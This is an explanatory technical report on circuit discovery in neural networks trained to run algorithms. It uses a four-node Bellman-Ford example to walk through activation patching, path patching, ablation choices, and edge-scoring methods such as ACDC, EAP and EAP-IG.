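# Circuit discovery in transformers and graph networks trained to execute algorithms

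## Networks that execute algorithms, and what a circuit in them is

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network's computation that is enough to carry out one behaviour, such as giving the length of the shortest path between two points. Circuit discovery means searching for such parts and testing whether each proposed part produces the behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it.

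A neural network is a long sequence of simple numerical operations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. A neuron, the smallest unit people usually discuss, takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function (often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero). Training finds weights that produce the right outputs but does not show how the network computes them, so researchers have to work out the method afterwards.

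Small networks trained on textbook algorithms are well suited to circuit discovery. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for circuits behind narrow behaviours in a language model, because explaining such a model on all its inputs was not feasible. Researchers had already explained the behaviour of some small single-task networks on every input in the training distribution. Algorithmic tasks are also exactly defined, and a short program can generate as many correctly labelled examples as needed. The Gradient's essay *Neural algorithmic reasoning* emphasises both advantages. The textbook algorithm is also a candidate for the mechanism the network has learned, so researchers have a specific procedure to look for. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022)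 covers thirty standard algorithms for tasks such as sorting, searching and path-finding, and records each algorithm's steps as well as its answer.

### Bellman-Ford and the networks that resemble it

A graph here is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge may carry a weight, which one can think of as a length. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest path from a source node to every other node. It keeps a current estimate d(v) for each node v, starting at 0 for the source and infinity everywhere else, and repeats one update at all nodes at once:

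d(v) ← min( d(v), min over neighbours u of v of [ d(u) + w(u,v) ] )

where w(u,v) is the weight of the edge between u and v. Take four nodes s, a, b and t, with s as the source and edge weights s–a 2, a–t 3, s–b 4 and b–t 2.

| | d(s) | d(a) | d(b) | d(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| After step 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | ∞ |
| After step 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The second step compares two routes to t, 2 + 3 = 5 through a and 4 + 2 = 6 through b, and keeps the smaller sum, which a third step does not change.

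The pair (d(a), d(b)) = (2, 4) is the intermediate state in this example. The algorithm computes these values on the way to its answer, and it needs only them and the weights of t's two edges to compute d(t). The whole sequence of rows is the trace. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) also uses "trace" for the sequence of internal states an algorithm goes through, while the original benchmark mostly uses "hints".

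The first term inside the minimum is the node's own old value. Some presentations omit it and instead give every node an edge of weight zero to itself, which is equivalent. Without either, the source in the example loses its 0 after the first step, and a and b return to infinity after the second. Node t still gets the correct answer, 5, but the trace is wrong.

A message-passing graph network takes a graph as its input and keeps a vector of activations h(v) at every node. One layer updates all of them:

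h′(v) = U( h(v), ⊕ over neighbours u of v of M( h(u), w(u,v) ) )

M is a small network that turns a neighbour's vector and the edge weight into a message. ⊕ combines the messages entry by entry, using a sum, mean, minimum or maximum, so the order of the neighbours doesn't matter. U is another small network, which combines the result with the node's old vector. Every node uses the same M and U, so the network runs on graphs of any size. If M adds the edge weight to the neighbour's distance, ⊕ takes the minimum and U keeps the smaller of the old and new distances, then one layer performs one step of Bellman-Ford. Because a network computes with ordinary numbers, infinity has to be replaced by a finite value. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, use any number larger than the sum of all the edge weights (12 would do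 for the four-node graph).

The resemblance extends to dynamic programming in general, the strategy of solving a problem by combining the solutions of smaller ones. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (Dudzik and Veličković, 2022) describes this strategy as computation over a graph whose nodes are the subproblems. In Bellman-Ford, the subproblems are the nodes of the input graph. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) calls this kind of match algorithmic alignment. A network aligns with an algorithm if each of its modules can be replaced by a function so that the whole simulates the algorithm, and each of those functions takes few examples to learn. A graph network has to learn only the sum inside the Bellman-Ford update, because its architecture already contains the loop over nodes and neighbours, while a plain feed-forward network has to learn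 the entire loop.

Sharing one local rule among all the nodes also keeps the training data small. In *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*, Fetrat Qharabagh, Back de Luca and colleagues (2026) train the rule on individual instructions, and the number of instructions stays constant or grows only logarithmically with the largest graph size. In an earlier construction with feed-forward networks, the number grows linearly or quadratically.

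The way a network aggregates messages can greatly affect its accuracy. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019), Veličković, Ying and colleagues trained networks on graphs of 20 nodes to predict each node's predecessor, the neighbour through which its shortest path arrives (for t, that is a). On graphs of 100 nodes, the network with maximum aggregation got 88.8% of the final predecessors right, against 43.9% with the mean and 37.3% with the sum. Maximum aggregation can compute the minimum that Bellman-Ford needs, because the smallest of several numbers is the one whose negative is largest. The networks were also trained to predict Bellman-Ford's intermediate distances. Without that requirement, the maximum network's accuracy fell to 78.8%.

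Alignment makes an algorithm easy to learn, but it does not establish that a given network has learned it. Veličković and colleagues' baseline message-passing network for the CLRS benchmark reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall) above 90% on nearly all thirty algorithms with inputs of 16 items, the size it trained on. With inputs of 64 items, it averaged 45%, so for many of those tasks it had not learned a procedure that works at every size. The textbook algorithm is only a hypothesis about the network, though a good one to start from.

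### Transformers

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. For the four-node example, the edges are written out as text, such as "s a 2, a t 3". The architecture doesn't mark which tokens stand for neighbouring nodes, so the network has to learn to find them.

Each position in the sequence has a vector, and each layer adds to that vector without overwriting it. The running total is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer L as

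h(L) = h(0) + the sum over layers k = 1 … L of [ attention(k) + feed-forward(k) ]

where h(0) is the initial encoding of the tokens. (They leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that is close to a linear map for any fixed input.)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention block contains several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of positions by the dot product of one position's query with the other's key, then applies the softmax function to turn the scores for each query into weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at the query's position. In graph network terms, this is an aggregation over all positions with weights that depend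 on the input. It comes close to selecting a single neighbour, as a minimum does, only when nearly all the weight falls on one position.

The feed-forward block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ separately at each position, using the same matrices at every position, where σ is the nonlinear function. The entries of σ(W₁h + b₁) are the block's hidden units, which most people call the transformer's neurons.

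### Computation graphs and circuits

To describe part of a network exactly, we first need to represent the network as a graph. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) defines a network's computation graph as the directed graph whose nodes are the network's components, with an edge from i to j whenever the output of i is part of the input to j. The graph has no cycles because computation runs one way, from input to output. If a network applies the same layer repeatedly, we draw each repetition separately so that the graph still has no cycles. The computation graph is different from the graph in a shortest-path problem, and studying graph networks involves both.

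The residual stream makes transformer graphs much denser than a diagram of stacked layers suggests. Each component reads the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so it has an edge from each of them. A transformer with two layers, each with one head and one feed-forward block, has six nodes, counting the token encoding and the output. Its computation graph has fifteen edges, compared with five if the nodes formed a simple chain. GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 32,000 edges in the version of the graph that Conmy and colleagues search.

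In this report, a circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph (some of the nodes and some of the edges between them) that a researcher proposes as sufficient for one behaviour. Showing that it is also necessary or minimal requires separate tests. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, instead define circuits as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task, while Barez and colleagues require only that the components jointly contribute to a behaviour.

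Whether a subgraph of the network is sufficient depends on the behaviour it must reproduce, which in practice is defined by a set of inputs and a measure of performance. Suppose the shortest path to t runs through a in every input graph in the set. A subgraph that ignores b then always gives the right distance to t, so it is a circuit for that behaviour, even though it fails on graphs where the route through b is shorter. Sufficiency also depends on the values carried by the omitted edges, since these still feed into the components that remain. Conmy and colleagues use activations from a different input, but other choices are possible.

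### What counts as a unit

The definition of a circuit does not specify what the components are. They may be whole layers, attention heads, the separate query, key and value inputs of a head, or single neurons, and this choice limits what an analysis can find. Splitting each head's input into query, key and value increases the number of edges in the small two-layer transformer from fifteen to twenty-three. The graph can then show that an earlier component affects where a head attends but not what it copies, which it cannot show when the units are whole heads.

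The choice of unit can have a large effect on results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits from five language models on six tasks, once with heads and feed-forward blocks as units and once with individual neurons. For each input they kept the 10% of units that scored as most important, and they defined the task's circuit as the units kept for at least half of the inputs. The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of any one input's circuit with the coarse units, but only 3.9% with neurons. However, switching off a task's own coarse circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off the circuits of other tasks. (These figures come from one of the study's two scoring methods; the other gave 78.4%, 4.5% and 5.4 points.) With neurons, switching off a task's own circuit harmed performance far more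 than switching off another task's. Depending on the unit, the same models therefore appear to have either general-purpose circuits that are stable across inputs or specialised circuits that vary from input to input.

The models in that study have at least 229,000 neurons each, and the figures may not carry over to a small network in which training has left only a few neurons in use, such as the shortest-path network in which He and colleagues found a circuit of ten edges out of 18,240. The word "neuron" can also mean different things in different studies. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, has two settings for what counts as a neuron in a feed-forward block. One counts the block's hidden units. The default counts the entries of the vector that the block reads from and writes to the residual stream, and there are typically a quarter as many of these.

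Shared weights raise a further problem. A graph network applies the same neurons at every node, so each neuron has one activation per node of the input graph. If a neuron holds the distance estimate, then after one step on the four-node example its value is 0 at s, 2 at a, 4 at b and the stand-in for infinity at t. Drawing a separate copy of the neuron for each node keeps d(a) and d(b) apart but ties the circuit to this particular graph. He and colleagues draw only one copy because they want a circuit that holds for all graphs. In their drawing the intermediate state (d(a), d(b)) occupies a single unit, so no subgraph of the network can include d(a) without d(b).

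The same choice comes up in transformers, which share weights across token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every component a separate node at every position. On one version of a task that involves working out which of two people receives an object, the graph for GPT-2 small then averages about 593,000 edges, roughly eighteen times as many as without positions. If a head does different jobs at different tokens, the circuit can include it at some tokens and leave it out at others.

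### Circuits, algorithms, representations and probes

A circuit is the part of a network where a computation happens, and locating it doesn't by itself show which algorithm the network runs. The task doesn't determine the algorithm either, because different algorithms can solve the same task. Veličković and colleagues illustrate this in the CLRS benchmark with sorting, where all algorithms return the same output for the same list and differ only in their traces. Shortest paths in the four-node graph are another example. Running Bellman-Ford backwards from t gives distance 3 for a and 2 for b, and the last step compares 2 + 3 with 4 + 2 at s and again finds 5. The backward procedure gives the same answer as the forward one on every undirected graph, but on this graph its intermediate state is (3, 2) instead of (2, 4). A researcher who finds a subgraph of the network sufficient for computing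 the distance doesn't yet know which of the two procedures it runs.

A representation is the form in which a network stores a value, and one algorithm allows many. Nerem and colleagues show this with a network of only five adjustable numbers. Apart from its ReLUs, which stay inactive in the relevant cases, its update is

d′(v) = c · min over u of [ p·d(u) + q·w(u,v) + r ] + e

and it performs a Bellman-Ford step exactly whenever c·p = c·q = 1 and c·r + e = 0. With p = q = c = 1 and r = e = 0, the two messages reaching t in the second step are 5 and 6. With p = q = 2 and c = ½ they are 10 and 12, and the output is still 5. Anyone looking for the number 5 among the messages of the second network would not find it, though the algorithm is the same. Larger networks have more room for such variation, and may store a value in several places. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction in activation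 space that tracks a concept, and even steers behaviour when someone alters it, may be only one of several representations of that concept.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read some quantity off a network's activations. (In the CLRS benchmark, "probe" instead means a labelled variable in the data.) If a probe recovers d(a) from the vector at node a, the information is present there, but the rest of the network may not use it. The probe may also be recovering something other than d(a). On the four-node graph, the distance to a after one step equals the weight of the edge s–a, so a probe that returned that weight would look just as accurate. Graphs in which the shortest route to a runs through some other node would separate the two quantities. Finding out whether the network uses the value requires what Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call intervention, as opposed to observation: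 changing the activation and seeing what happens to the answer at t.

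## Activation patching

Activation patching, the usual way of intervening on a network, replaces an activation in one run with its value on a different input to see how the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. The clean run processes the input under study and saves the network's activations. The corrupted run processes a matched input that has a different answer. The patched run repeats the corrupted run but overwrites one activation with its saved clean value. In one example, the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If overwriting one layer's output brings back "Paris", that output carries information about which landmark the prompt names.

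A language model scores every possible next token, and these scores are its logits. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted one, here Paris minus Rome. To compare patches across prompts, Zhang and Nanda normalise it:

score = ( LD_patched − LD_corrupted ) / ( LD_clean − LD_corrupted )

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the score is 6/8 = 0.75. Scores can also fall outside this range, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, treats as a sign that the patched activation interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the computation. When a network outputs a single number, such as a distance, that number can replace the logit difference, as in *Where Computation Lives Inside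 TabPFN* (2026).

### Patching the four-node graph

Bellman-Ford is simple enough to patch by hand if we treat each node's distance estimate as a separate component. The clean input is the four-node graph, with answer 5. The corrupted input is the same graph with the weight of s–a raised from 2 to 5, so the route through a has length 8 and the answer becomes 6, the length of the route through b.

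| Run | d(a) | d(b) | Answer d(t) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with clean d(a) | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Corrupted, with clean d(b) | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Patching d(a) fully restores the answer. Patching d(b) does nothing, because b's estimate is 4 in both runs. Yet the computation does use d(b), since the corrupted answer of 6 comes directly from it. If we instead corrupt the graph by lowering s–b to 1, the answer becomes 3, patching d(b) restores it to 5, and patching d(a) scores 0. A patching score therefore measures a component's role in the difference between two particular inputs.

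In trained transformers, the heads that activation patching detects can depend on which words are corrupted. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposes a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit includes three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John" and patched one head at a time, they detected at most one of the three. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method detected all three.

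### Denoising and noising

Denoising copies clean values into a corrupted run, and noising copies corrupted values into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. With s–a corrupted, d(a) passes both tests. In the noising test, replacing its clean value of 2 with the corrupted value of 5 changes the answer from 5 to 6.

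Denoising shows that a component is sufficient only in a weak sense, because the patched run still contains everything the corruption left unchanged and everything that went into the patched activation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next position, where a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted input is random words, denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because its clean value already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone fails, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising any of these parts breaks the answer, so noising reveals the whole chain.

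Noising does worse when a network has two ways to reach the same answer. If s–b is 3 instead of 4 in the clean graph, both routes cost 5. Writing d(a) = 5 into the clean run then leaves the answer at 5, because the route through b still costs 5. Raising s–a alone doesn't change the answer either, so the denominator of the score is zero. To see what a and b do, we need a corrupted input that lengthens both routes, for instance with s–a at 5 and s–b at 6.

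| Values that reach t | d(a) | d(b) | Answer d(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both corrupted | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| a corrupted, b clean | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| a clean, b corrupted | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Noising d(a) and denoising d(b) both give the third row, with identical activations. Only the baseline differs. The result suggests that a doesn't matter when we compare it with the clean answer of 5, but shows that b is enough to restore the answer when we compare it with the corrupted answer of 8. So if noising a component has no effect, the rest of the network can produce the same answer without it, but the network may still use it.

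Heimersheim and Nanda call this an OR structure, since either component is enough. Noising one member of an OR does nothing, while denoising any member restores the behaviour. In an AND structure every member is required, and the results are reversed. The same minimum can be either structure, depending on which graph we call clean. If the clean graph is the one with the long routes, its answer stays at 8 only if both estimates stay long. Noising either one then drops the answer to 5, and denoising only one in the other graph leaves the answer at 5.

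Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third structure, the ADDER, whose members make separate contributions that sum, so patching in either direction reveals all of them. They propose searching for a circuit in both directions. Edges found only under noising belong to ANDs, those found only under denoising to ORs, and those found under both to ADDERs. This classification becomes unreliable if one search returns many more edges than the other. In GPT-2 small, on the task with the two names, the OR edges came almost entirely from heads with the same function, and the AND edges typically came from heads with different functions.

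Heads that do the same job can act as backups. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup name movers and suspected that dropout, which randomly disables units during training, had encouraged them to form. Backups usually compensate only in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work that put the compensation at about 70%, which would leave the original head's effect detectable but make the head look much less important than it is.

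Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact expression for the gap between the two directions. Write Y(clean; M corrupted) for the output on the clean input when component M has its corrupted value, and similarly for the other combinations. Then

Y(clean) − Y(clean; M corrupted) = [ Y(corrupted; M clean) − Y(corrupted) ] + INT

The left side is the noising effect and the bracket is the denoising effect. The interaction, INT, measures how much M's effect depends on the state of everything else. For d(a) in the graph with two equal routes, the noising effect is 5 − 5 = 0 and the denoising effect is 5 − 8 = −3, so the interaction is 3 and exactly cancels the denoising effect. In the original graph, with only s–a corrupted, both effects are −1 and the interaction is zero, because nothing else that t reads has changed.

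The interaction tends to shrink as the clean and corrupted inputs become more alike, and it vanishes when the later layers respond linearly to the change. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by each effect. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task whose inputs differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. On the two-name task, with unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, it was 0.509, and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Ranking by denoising alone doesn't solve this, because heads that detect the repeated name matter only when other heads are active too, so they score close to zero.

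Vaidyanathan and colleagues also examined 129 small transformers whose weights the Tracr compiler generated directly from programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero everywhere. Patching is therefore likely to look more reliable on compiled networks than on trained ones.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects everything computed after it, so it can show that a component matters without showing which later components use its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes the value along only one route. They take a head's output from a second input and pass it to a chosen receiver, keep the other heads in between at their original values, and recompute everything after the receiver as normal. By patching routes straight to the logits, they found the three name movers and two heads that lower the right answer's logit. They then patched routes into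 the name movers' queries, found four heads that steer the name movers' attention, and continued backwards from there.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the signal. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second case has a direct path from A to the output.

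Bellman-Ford offers a similar case. Suppose we add an edge a–b of weight 1 to the original graph and corrupt s–a from 2 to 5 as before. Denoising d(a) brings the answer back to 5, but the value 2 could have reached t directly (2 + 3) or through b (2 + 1 + 2). Patching d(a) only in the message from a to t gives 5, and patching it only in the message from a to b also gives 5, one step later. If a–b has weight 3 instead, the ordinary patch still gives 5, but patching only the message to b leaves the answer at 6, because b already has a shorter route from s.

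Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write the network out so that each path has its own copy of the input. For a two-layer network with layers f₀ and f₁, both adding to a residual stream, the output is

f₁( f₀(x₃) + x₂ ) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where all four copies of x are normally equal. To test the claim that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s output, we replace x₃ with a different input and leave the others alone. If the claim is true, the output won't change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score such a claim by how much of the effect of changing all the relevant paths it accounts for, on a scale where 100% means the output never changes. They applied this to induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In a small two-layer transformer, the paths in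 the simplest published account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect. Adding routes through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, among others, raised this to 48.6%. The simplest account therefore left out much of what the heads were reading.

### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation switches a component off by replacing its activation with a value the researcher chooses. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input. Noising with a corrupted input is a form of resampling ablation.

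In the original four-node graph, if we replace d(b) with x, the answer becomes min(5, x + 2). Any x of 3 or more leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose that in the dataset the weight of s–b takes each whole-number value from 1 to 7 equally often, while the other weights stay fixed.

| Replacement for d(b) | Value | Answer d(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2 |
| Stand-in for infinity | 12 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 5 |
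| Resampled | 1 to 7 | 3, 4 or 5 (average 4.57) |

Setting d(b) to zero makes b look vital, and setting it to a large number makes b look irrelevant. Neither value is neutral, because in this algorithm zero marks the source and 12 marks a node that has not been reached yet. The effect of setting a neuron to zero also depends on how the network stores distances. If a neuron held 10 − d(b), setting it to zero would represent a distance of 10, and the answer would stay at 5.

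Mean ablation avoids absurd values but can hide a real effect. Here, b provides the shortest route in two of seven cases, but the average distance to b is too long to matter. Resampling detects those two cases. It also uses only replacement values that the network actually produces, while an average may not be such a value.

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation for a related reason. Later components may rely on an activation's usual value as if it were a constant, and zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. They instead replaced activations with averages over sentences with three unrelated names, calculated separately for each sentence template. This preserves the grammar, which is constant within a template, and removes the information about which name is repeated. The choice of sentences to average over therefore determines what a mean ablation removes.

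The choice of replacement matters more in some cases than in others. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in the experiments described earlier, then repeated them with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn that the choice may change which circuit a search recovers for the same model and task. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a newer option, optimal ablation, as choosing the replacement that distorts the network least.

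Patching in a value from a real input can still create a state that no input would produce. Denoising d(a) in the four-node graph, for example, sets the estimate for a to 2 while the edge s–a still has weight 5. This doesn't affect Bellman-Ford, because t's update doesn't use that edge, but a trained network might combine the two values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often push activations outside their natural range, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not.

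### Choosing corrupted inputs and metrics

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors that encode the key tokens, and the other swaps those tokens for similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower example. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. In GPT-2 small, noise also appeared to disturb the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers gave the correct name 58% of their attention; with noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers brought back the full logit difference after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens whenever suitable replacements exist, and trying several choices of tokens to swap.

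Heimersheim and Nanda suggest making small changes to the input when exploring, so that each result has a narrow interpretation. To confirm a finished circuit, they advise using a wide range of inputs that vary everything the circuit is supposed to depend on. The findings of Vaidyanathan and colleagues also favour pairs of similar inputs, because these keep the interaction small. In the four-node graph, however, changing only s–a gives an interaction of zero but no information about b. Noising is still the default in more recent tools, including *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text, where zero ablation is recommended only when no matched pair of inputs is available.

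The choice of output metric also matters. Both pairs of researchers prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. Each component adds to the residual stream, so its effect on the logits is roughly additive. Its effect on the probability is not, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. For a harmful head, that meant an effect below about −0.027. But the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. They missed one of the two heads known to push against the answer, which scored −0.022, but detected both when they used the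 logit difference.

The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that simply damages the model will lower the logit of the wrong answer, which looks like progress towards the right one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately and computing several metrics. They reserve all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy mainly for confirming a circuit. For example, suppose a network reports t's predecessor in the original four-node graph. Raising d(a) from 2 to 2.5 lengthens the shortest route from 5 to 5.5, but a is still the predecessor, and accuracy doesn't change until d(a) passes 3.

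## Scoring and searching edges

Wang and colleagues traced routes through GPT-2 small by hand, whereas automated methods treat every edge of the computation graph as a candidate and keep those the behaviour depends on. They work with edges because a component may send its output to hundreds of later components, only a few of which use it for the task. Keeping the whole component would add all of its outgoing edges to the circuit.

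Testing every edge is difficult because there are so many. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, report 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Patching one edge takes a forward pass (a run of the network from input to output) for each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, so testing every edge on 1,000 pairs takes more than 32 million passes. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

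Running a finished circuit is much cheaper, at one patched pass per pair whatever its size. Hanna and colleagues give each component v the input

input(v) = sum over edges u→v of [ z(u) if the edge is in the circuit, z′(u) if not ]

where z(u) is u's output in the current run and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. They then measure the circuit's faithfulness with the same normalised score as for a single patch, putting the circuit's performance in place of the patched run's. A circuit that performs as well as the full model scores 1.

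### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the whole graph and goes through the nodes from the output back to the input. For each edge into a node, it replaces the clean value with the corrupted one and measures how far the output moves from the full model's, usually by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If the change is smaller than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it puts the edge back. A smaller τ leaves a larger circuit.

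ACDC's removals are permanent, so it tests each edge with all earlier removals in place. This helps when two routes give the same answer. In the version of the four-node graph where both routes have length 5, removing a→t or b→t alone changes nothing, so testing each edge separately would discard both, and the answer would become the corrupted run's 8. ACDC removes whichever it tests first, say a→t. Removing b→t would then raise the answer to 8, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is sufficient but leaves out a, and testing the edges in the other order would leave out b instead.

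On a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found. The search is slow because it needs a forward pass for every candidate edge.

### Estimating every edge at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces these separate tests with an estimate from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each internal value changes. A single backward pass computes it for the whole network. Writing L for the loss, a number that rises as performance falls, the score of an edge from u to v is

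score(u→v) = ( z′(u) − z(u) ) · ∇ᵥL

The first factor is the change in u's output between the clean and corrupted runs. The second is the gradient of L with respect to v's input, taken on the clean run. Their dot product estimates how much L would rise if we corrupted that edge alone. One forward pass on each prompt gives every z and z′, and one backward pass gives the gradient at every v, so these three passes are enough to score all 32,491 edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) that EAP recovered known circuits better than all earlier methods, averaged over their tasks.

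The estimate is exact only if the output changes at a constant rate between the two values, and Bellman-Ford doesn't meet this condition. In the original four-node graph, the answer is min( d(a) + 3, d(b) + 2 ). Because a's route is shorter, the gradient is 1 with respect to d(a) and 0 with respect to d(b).

Raising d(a) from 2 to 5 changes the answer from 5 to 6, a true effect of +1. EAP multiplies the change of 3 by the gradient of 1 and estimates +3, because the gradient doesn't reflect that b's route takes over once d(a) passes 3. Lowering d(b) from 4 to 1 changes the answer from 5 to 3, a true effect of −2, but EAP multiplies −3 by a gradient of 0 and estimates 0. EAP therefore gives b no importance, though b has a larger true effect than a.

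Other common operations cause the same errors. A ReLU neuron with an input of −1 outputs 0 and has a gradient of 0, so EAP estimates that a patch raising the input to 4 has no effect, although the output also rises to 4. Softmax flattens out when one position gets nearly all the attention. If a head attends to two positions and the first scores 5 higher, the first gets 99.3% of the weight. A patch that reverses the difference moves about 99 percentage points of weight to the second position, but the gradient predicts a shift of about 7. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes flatness around the clean run as a known cause of underestimates in EAP.

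### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues proposed, measures the gradient at several points between the two inputs and averages it:

score(u→v) = ( z′(u) − z(u) ) · (1/m) × sum over k = 1 … m of ∇ᵥL at the input x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

Here x and x′ are the vectors that encode the clean and corrupted tokens, and m is the number of points. In the four-node graph, we can change d(a) or d(b) directly. As d(a) goes from 2 to 5, the gradient is 1 for the first third and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the estimated effect is 1/3 × 3 = +1. As d(b) goes from 4 to 1, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so the estimated effect is 2/3 × (−3) = −2. Both estimates are exact.

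| Estimate | d(a) from 2 to 5 | d(b) from 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | +1 | −2 |
| Gradient at the clean value (EAP) | +3 | 0 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Average over five points | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| Average over the whole path | +1 | −2 |

Hanna and colleagues use five points, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. They also tried averaging the gradients at the two ends, and EAP-IG beat this simpler method on only one of six tasks.

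However, EAP-IG changes the whole input at once, so many activations in a real network change together. If d(a) rises from 2 to 5 while d(b) falls from 4 to 1, a's route is the shorter one for only the first sixth of the interpolation path. The scores are then +0.5 for a and −2.5 for b, which add up to the true joint change of −2. Changing d(a) alone would have an effect of +1, and changing d(b) alone would have an effect of −2, for a total of −1. The remaining −1 comes from the interaction between the two changes, and EAP-IG adds half of it to each score. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that EAP-IG spreads such interactions over the scores of individual edges without showing which pairs of edges interact.

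*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the plain gradient estimate for whole components with real patching, using the five components with the largest true effects across fourteen model-task pairs. The average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by the estimate. Most of the error came from nonlinearity in the layers after the patched component, and correcting only for the curvature of the component itself made the estimates worse.

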